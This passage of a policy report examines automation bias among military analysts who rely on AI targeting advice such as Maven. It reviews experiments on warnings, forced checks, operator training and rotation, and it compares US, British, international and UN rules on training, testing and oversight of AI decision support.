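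Students who had read nothing about accuracy later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups did, but they had still followed its advice on the images that mattered. In a third experiment, people who got both the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

The task was easy to check, which probably explains why the warning didn't make people reject good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people harder questions, including logic problems from a law school entrance test. Participants answered, saw a chatbot's advice and answered again. The advice came unchanged, with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or without the final answer, which participants had to work out themselves. On the logic problems, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 46.1% after the advice,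 but would have reached 62.1% if participants had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the chatbot's.

None of the three changes significantly improved accuracy. The disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad on the logic problems, but not when they estimated how many beans were in a jar. The other changes mostly made people rely less on the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect as users get used to it. A warning about a particular weakness, such as old satellite images, should be more useful, because the user then knows what to check.

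Changing the advice may work better than adding a warning. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. A biased AI's recommendations made both groups choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only attached a descriptive flag to the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. Maven could similarly flag a possible launcher without recommending a strike, but a flag would probably also be less persuasive when the software was right.

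### Forced checks

A forced check makes the user do something before accepting advice, such as answering questions or waiting. The test closest to military work involved 156 people analysing cyber intelligence from intercepted signals, imagery and open sources. Some worked normally, and others used one of three aids: questions that challenged the conclusion, a prompt to think of alternative scenarios, or help with reasoning about probabilities. The challenging questions worked best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points compared with working normally. They helped most when the evidence was ambiguous.

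This is encouraging because chatbots and other AI tools often advise analysts on ambiguous evidence. But if the groups were equal in size, each had only 39 people, and the effect was unusually large (1.3 standard deviations). Small groups can exaggerate an effect, so a larger study may find a smaller one. The published summary also doesn't separate the results for good and bad advice, so it is unclear whether the questions made people reject some correct conclusions.

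In an online experiment, researchers analysed answers from 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, helped by a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice with a simple explanation followed it 64% of the time. Forced checks reduced this to 48%. They also raised the share of correct answers on these questions from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI got 49% right. Across all questions, the checks made almost no difference (57% correct compared with 56%). They are therefore more useful where following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

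Forced checks don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three of them failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed especially with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Users also tend to dislike the most effective checks, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), and too much friction can make users perform worse. An officer with 60 names to review may soon paste the same answer into every box. It would make sense to save the questions for ambiguous cases and have somebody read a sample of the answers.

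### Practice with planted errors

Instructors could give operators of accurate systems more practice at catching mistakes by planting wrong recommendations in exercises and telling trainees afterwards which ones they missed. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends this for doctors, along with a pause whenever the AI's advice conflicts with the patient's condition. *Bias Vs. Bots* proposes officer training built around Operation Broken Signal, a fictional scenario in which an adversary distorts the information. Both are proposals, so they don't show how well the practice works.

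There is indirect evidence that showing operators an AI system's failures during training would make them rely on it less. Vicente and Matute cite research in which people who saw an AI fail early on followed it less afterwards. In the mammogram test, the radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which may be one reason they trusted the wrong ones that followed. A course that shows only a system's successes could have the same effect on operators.

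But early failures can make people distrust good advice. If instructors plant ten errors in 50 recommendations, trainees may expect one error in five from a system that makes one in 100. Instructors should tell them the real rate and plant errors where the system tends to fail. Planting errors in a live system would be too dangerous, because a missed error could lead to a strike.

### Limits on approvals and rotation

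A limit on how many targets one person may approve in an hour would stop commanders from cutting reviews to a few seconds, which would make a proper check possible but wouldn't ensure that anyone does one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes mixed evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. The Belgian drone experiment found no effect of time pressure on how often participants attacked. More time probably helps most when there is something to look up, such as a recent photograph of a building.

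A limit would let some targets escape, and commanders might get round it by having more junior officers approve strikes. They might also treat it as a quota, and come to expect 12 approvals an hour because that is the maximum. A limit would therefore need a rule that nobody has to reach it, and an exception for urgent threats.

Rotating operators often could counter the fading attention that Parasuraman and colleagues found in people who, while doing other tasks, monitored software whose reliability stayed constant. Relieving operators of other tasks, such as radio duty, might work as well. Neither gauge-monitoring experiment tested rotation.

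A new operator may also miss a gradual change, such as the one soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed in Maven as the weather changed. If operators rotate every hour, each would need a written record of recent errors and some overlap with the person they replace.

### Regular work without the system

Analysts can keep their skills by sometimes working without AI, and their superiors can use the results to check whether those skills are fading. Berger and colleagues found that people who were more accurate alone were also more accurate with AI advice, so this practice could also make analysts more accurate when they use AI again.

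Switching off the software isn't enough, however, because people can keep making its mistakes, as many did in Vicente and Matute's experiments. In the second experiment, after the AI was gone, people who had received no warning still misclassified about 28% of the type of image it had got wrong, compared with about 14% for people who had been warned. An analyst who has learned from Maven to see tankers as launchers could keep doing so without it. Unaided practice therefore needs cases with known answers, so that someone can correct the analyst.

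Working without the software reduces output. In the earlier example, preparing a target took 65 minutes with software and 300 without it. A unit that worked unaided one day in ten would prepare about 8% fewer targets. That loss matters little in peacetime but is harder to accept during a large attack, so units could do most of their unaided work between deployments.

### Psychological support

Support is meant for people who approve killings and later suffer from guilt or doubt. The distress found among drone crews is evidence that such people need support, but it doesn't show which kind works. The need comes mainly from taking part in killing, so officers who approve strikes on a colleague's advice should get the same support as those who approve them on an AI's advice, even if they approve far fewer.

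Counselling takes people away from duty, and some may avoid it if they think it will harm their careers. Counsellors also have to relieve guilt without making officers less careful with the next recommendation. To judge the system better, officers need feedback on which of their approvals were wrong, but that feedback may be what distresses them. A force should have support ready before it starts giving this feedback.

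### Protection for people who refuse a recommendation

An officer who doubts a recommendation may still approve it if refusing means extra work or an argument with a superior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra effort. The task was office work with no superior involved, but the result suggests that even a small burden discourages people from disagreeing with an AI. Software designers could at least make rejecting a target as quick as approving it.

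Protection from punishment is harder to design. A rule that nobody may be punished for rejecting AI advice would also protect someone who rejects all of it. In the first section's example, a sceptical user who stopped 50 wrongful strikes also rejected 90 sound recommendations. If those recommendations were to strike missile launchers, people on the user's own side might die.

A narrower rule could protect anyone who gives an honest reason based on the evidence, even if the reason proves wrong. The officer would write one line, such as "no image since 2019", and a second person would look at the target. The unit's responsible AI officer, a post CSET recommends, could keep these records and report recurring complaints to the developers. Superiors would also have to question approvals as closely as refusals, or officers would learn that agreeing is safer.

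## What militaries and international agreements require for AI users

No treaty sets out how armed forces must prepare people to use AI advice. Governments leave that to national policies and voluntary declarations. The United States has one of the most detailed policies, but it covers weapons and mostly leaves out software that only advises.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It requires both kinds to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

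The military services must certify that operators have been trained in what the weapon can do and in the tactics and rules for using it. They must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the machine does. Such controls might have helped the Patriot officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" in 2003.

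Testing must also be realistic. The services must test again when the software changes and watch for changes in the surroundings that call for new tests. The directive's definition of a failure includes human error and "faulty human-machine interaction", so testers should look for crews that trust their weapon too much, even though the directive doesn't name automation bias.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some defensive systems, such as those that protect a ship from incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

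The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks points out. Yet in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's text, which defines weapons that need no further human input and explains how to get them approved.

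Nobody has formally defined "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how forces use the weapon. Flexibility is reasonable, since a crew facing a missile can't take the ten minutes that would suit reviewing a strike on a building. But the phrase gives an inspector no basis for deciding that a 20-second review was too short.

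### Why advice mostly falls outside it

The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons whose own software points out possible targets to an operator or ranks the ones the operator has selected. Whether the directive covers a piece of advice therefore depends on whether the software giving it is part of a weapon. The directive requires the service to test a missile battery whose software marks a truck as a launcher and to certify the battery's operators, but it requires neither if Maven marks the same truck on a map.

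The legal argument that Maven is part of a weapon system is weak. The Pentagon's dictionary defines the term broadly, as one or more weapons together with the equipment, services and people they need to be self-sufficient. Maven does send fire orders to the guns, but a howitzer can fire without it.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to add decision-support systems to the directive. They propose naming one accountable person for each attack that relies on AI recommendations, logging how the software reached its output, and making legal reviews of the software mandatory. They also want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle, which would take a lot of staff time in a large campaign. Even at five minutes for each of six steps, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 500 staff-hours, slightly more than 20 people could work in 24 hours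 without a break.

Applying the whole directive to software that gives advice would be excessive, because three of the Pentagon's most senior officials can't approve every tool that sorts images. But the directive already requires certified operators and realistic tests for semi-autonomous weapons without requiring the senior review, and the Pentagon could treat software that recommends targets the same way.

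### The order to revise it

In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that early September deadline. The 2023 version still seems to be the latest it has published.

The memorandum doesn't specify whether the update should cover advice. Just Security said the update should at least settle where AI agents that propose courses of action belong. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including cases that result from targeting recommendations. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update at the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that his team had written it to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

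Other parts of the memorandum may matter more to Maven users, because they apply to AI throughout the military and intelligence agencies. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, and 120 days to develop an AI curriculum and standard methods for testing AI. The memorandum also requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so the people writing these safeguards have also been told to move quickly.

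The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This should make it harder for a developer to suddenly alter the advice every user gets. But the memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell analysts about an approved change or retrain them.

### What Congress has done

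Two sections of the US *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* cover autonomous weapons and AI models, but not the people who read AI advice. Section 1061 requires notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09 and adds provisions on legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. Another section, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite, sets up a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models.

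The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the next year's defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the main requirements are that operators can supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and that the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

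Records and near-miss reports would be useful for AI advice as well as for weapons. After Minab, investigators could have checked records to see what Maven displayed about the school and which data it used. The public learned of the near miss involving the Chinese ship only because four people talked to CNN. How much the bill would help in such cases depends on whether its rules cover systems like Maven.

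At least one part of the bill clearly covers AI advice. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill would put this vague phrase from the directive into law without explaining what the judgement consists of. A commander could therefore comply by reading every file or, arguably, by glancing at a list.

The committee's text bans the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not regulate AI advice about nuclear weapons, including the use of AI to choose targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning that use too, in a separate bill.

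In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong rules in the defence bill. The bill had not become law by early December.

### The Political Declaration and Britain's JSP 936

The clearest international statement about training is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is voluntary. The United States launched it in February 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. Its final version asks states to train everyone who uses military AI or approves its use. The training should teach them enough about a system's capabilities and limits to judge when to rely on it, and should reduce the risk of automation bias.

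The declaration goes beyond the American directive by naming automation bias and by covering military AI in general, including decision-support systems. A commander who approves a strike on Maven's recommendation therefore needs training under the declaration, even if the commander never uses the software. But the declaration is not legally binding, and nobody inspects the training. It also sets no length, content or pass mark for the training, so a government could meet it with a one-hour slide presentation.

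Britain's rules are narrower in reach but firmer. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, an internal directive that staff must follow, though it is not a law. It covers AI across the ministry and the armed forces, including software that steers drones, recommends targets or sorts invoices, and calls for more care where the risks are greater.

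JSP 936 implements ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One of them requires the relevant people to understand an AI system and its output well enough for their role, and requires designers to build in ways to help them. Each major defence organisation also appoints a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. This role resembles the responsible AI officer that CSET recommends for every unit, but a senior officer far from the targeting cell is less likely to notice that analysts have stopped opening the source images.

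The Australian Army's formal doctrine does not yet include procedures for AI targeting, so an article on The Cove offers five drafts that units could work from. The article also compares the standards that the United States, Britain, NATO and Israel have published for AI targeting. Local procedures may fit a unit's work well, but two units in the same operation could check the same kind of recommendation differently.

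### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

For more than a decade, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Some earlier drafts from these talks included requests for states to train operators and reduce automation bias among them. Those drafts are not legally binding, and states have not yet agreed on a binding text.

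The convention's review conference in November 2026 did not start negotiations on a binding treaty, because the convention works by consensus and the United States and Russia objected. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. By one campaign group's count, 98 of the convention's 128 states supported or were open to negotiating binding rules.

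Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that in the last hours, at about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had gone. Løvold also calls a report that the expert group adopted in September heavily watered down. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference considered the result a significant step forward, and it at least commits every state to two more years of drafting.

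Even a strong treaty might not help people who use AI advice, because the talks concern autonomous weapons and Maven leaves the attack to a person. Unless the drafters widened the scope, rules about automation bias would protect the crew supervising an autonomous gun but not the analyst who confirms a name on a list. Widening it would be difficult when states can't agree on autonomous weapons alone. The director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots mentioned AI in the targeting cycle when she criticised the outcome of the talks, so some campaigners see the two problems as connected.

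### Courses, certificates and tests in practice

American forces' training requirements differ among users. Under the targeting doctrine, staff who estimate civilian harm need training and certification. When Probasco described Maven, before it became a programme of record, its users had no comparable formal training. An officer could therefore need certification to estimate how many people a strike on a building might kill, but not to accept the software's identification of that building as a military base.

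The number of users makes this harder to fix. Maven's user base roughly doubled to over 100,000 between January and September 2026, so about half were new to it. A two-day course for 100,000 people, in classes of 20, would take 10,000 instructor-days, or a year's work for about 45 instructors. The larger loss would be the 200,000 days users spent away from their jobs. A force could reduce this loss by starting with the people who nominate, check or approve targets.

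The curriculum Trump ordered is meant for "relevant personnel" across the military and the intelligence agencies, and should teach them what current AI can and can't do. Officials who buy systems or set deadlines need that knowledge as much as operators do, since a general who thinks Maven checks the age of its data may allow too little time for anyone else to check it. But general lessons about AI don't replace practice on a particular system. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it most.

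Certification standards also differ widely. Under Directive 3000.09, the services must certify that operators have been through training, a requirement an operator could meet just by attending. CSET's proposal is stricter because users would have to show what they understand. For automation bias, the most direct way to show this would be a test that includes some wrong recommendations.

Such a test has to include enough wrong recommendations that operators are unlikely to pass by luck. Suppose they must catch 80% of them to pass. If the test has five, an operator who catches only half in ordinary work has almost a one-in-five chance of passing. With 20, that chance falls below 1%. The directive leaves such details to the services and doesn't require operators to qualify again after a software update.

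Judging by what they publish, armed forces test people and software together less often than they test either alone. The Air Force's DASH experiments compared crews with and without AI tools, but no rule made fielding anything conditional on the results. Directive 3000.09 does set such a condition for autonomous weapons that need senior approval. Before fielding them, officials must verify that the controls, training and tactics have been shown to let people exercise judgement. If the Pentagon applied that condition to Maven, it would have to test real analysts on realistic files, some of them out of date, and count the ones they approved.

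### Checking intelligence that AI wrote

The Pentagon's AI principles require systems to be traceable, meaning that relevant staff can understand the methods and data behind them. But as Schuler notes, CNN found in September 2026 that there was still no single standard for verifying AI-produced information.

American intelligence agencies have general standards that require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain how uncertain their conclusions are, whatever tools they use. A report that turned a chatbot's guess about a ship's cargo into a firm statement would not meet these standards. But the standards assume that the author has read the sources, and an analyst who hasn't can only repeat the chatbot's description of them.

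Agencies have good reasons to keep some of their own procedures, since checking a translated phone call takes different skills from checking a cargo list. A shared minimum standard would matter most when a report leaves the organisation that wrote it, because its new readers don't know that organisation's procedures. They would need to know which parts AI wrote and whether a person had opened the original sources, and the commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship apparently didn't know either.

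### Who trains, tests, stops and checks

The texts now in force differ most in whom they cover. They have much more in common in what they leave out.

| | Who needs training | What needs testing | Who may stop the process | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Directive 3000.09** (weapons only) | Operators, and commanders so that they understand the weapon's limits | The weapon in realistic conditions, and again after changes | Operators can switch off functions | The services and the Pentagon's testing office, plus three senior officials for most autonomous weapons |
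| **NSPM-11** (all national security AI) | "Relevant personnel" | AI systems, by standard methods that officials had to propose | The government; companies must not be able to disable a system | Commanders and heads of agencies |
| **Political Declaration** (all military AI, voluntary) | Everyone who uses military AI or approves its use | Safety, security and effectiveness throughout a system's life | States should be able to switch a system off | Each state checks itself |
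| **JSP 936** (all British defence AI) | People whose role requires them to understand the system | AI systems throughout their life | No special power for an operator who doubts a target | Senior officers inside defence |

The texts that let people stop anything only let them switch off a machine. That works for an autonomous weapon that has started to attack the wrong vehicles. It is much less useful to an analyst who trusts Maven in general but doubts one building it has recommended as a target, because switching Maven off would also halt hundreds of sound recommendations. The analyst needs the authority to hold a single target until someone has rechecked it. Commanders already have that authority, but none of these texts gives it to the people most likely to notice a mistake.

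Organisations that use the software do almost all of the compliance checks themselves. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the June memorandum places accountability in the chain of command and not with outside regulators. This is practical because commanders have access to secret records and can change a procedure the same day. But a commander who decides that 1,000 targets need approval by tomorrow also decides whether the reviews were adequate.

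The Pentagon's office for operational testing comes closest to being an independent check, because it is separate from the services that buy and use the equipment. The Senate committee wants the office to make sure that the systems covered by the committee's bill work in realistic conditions. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.
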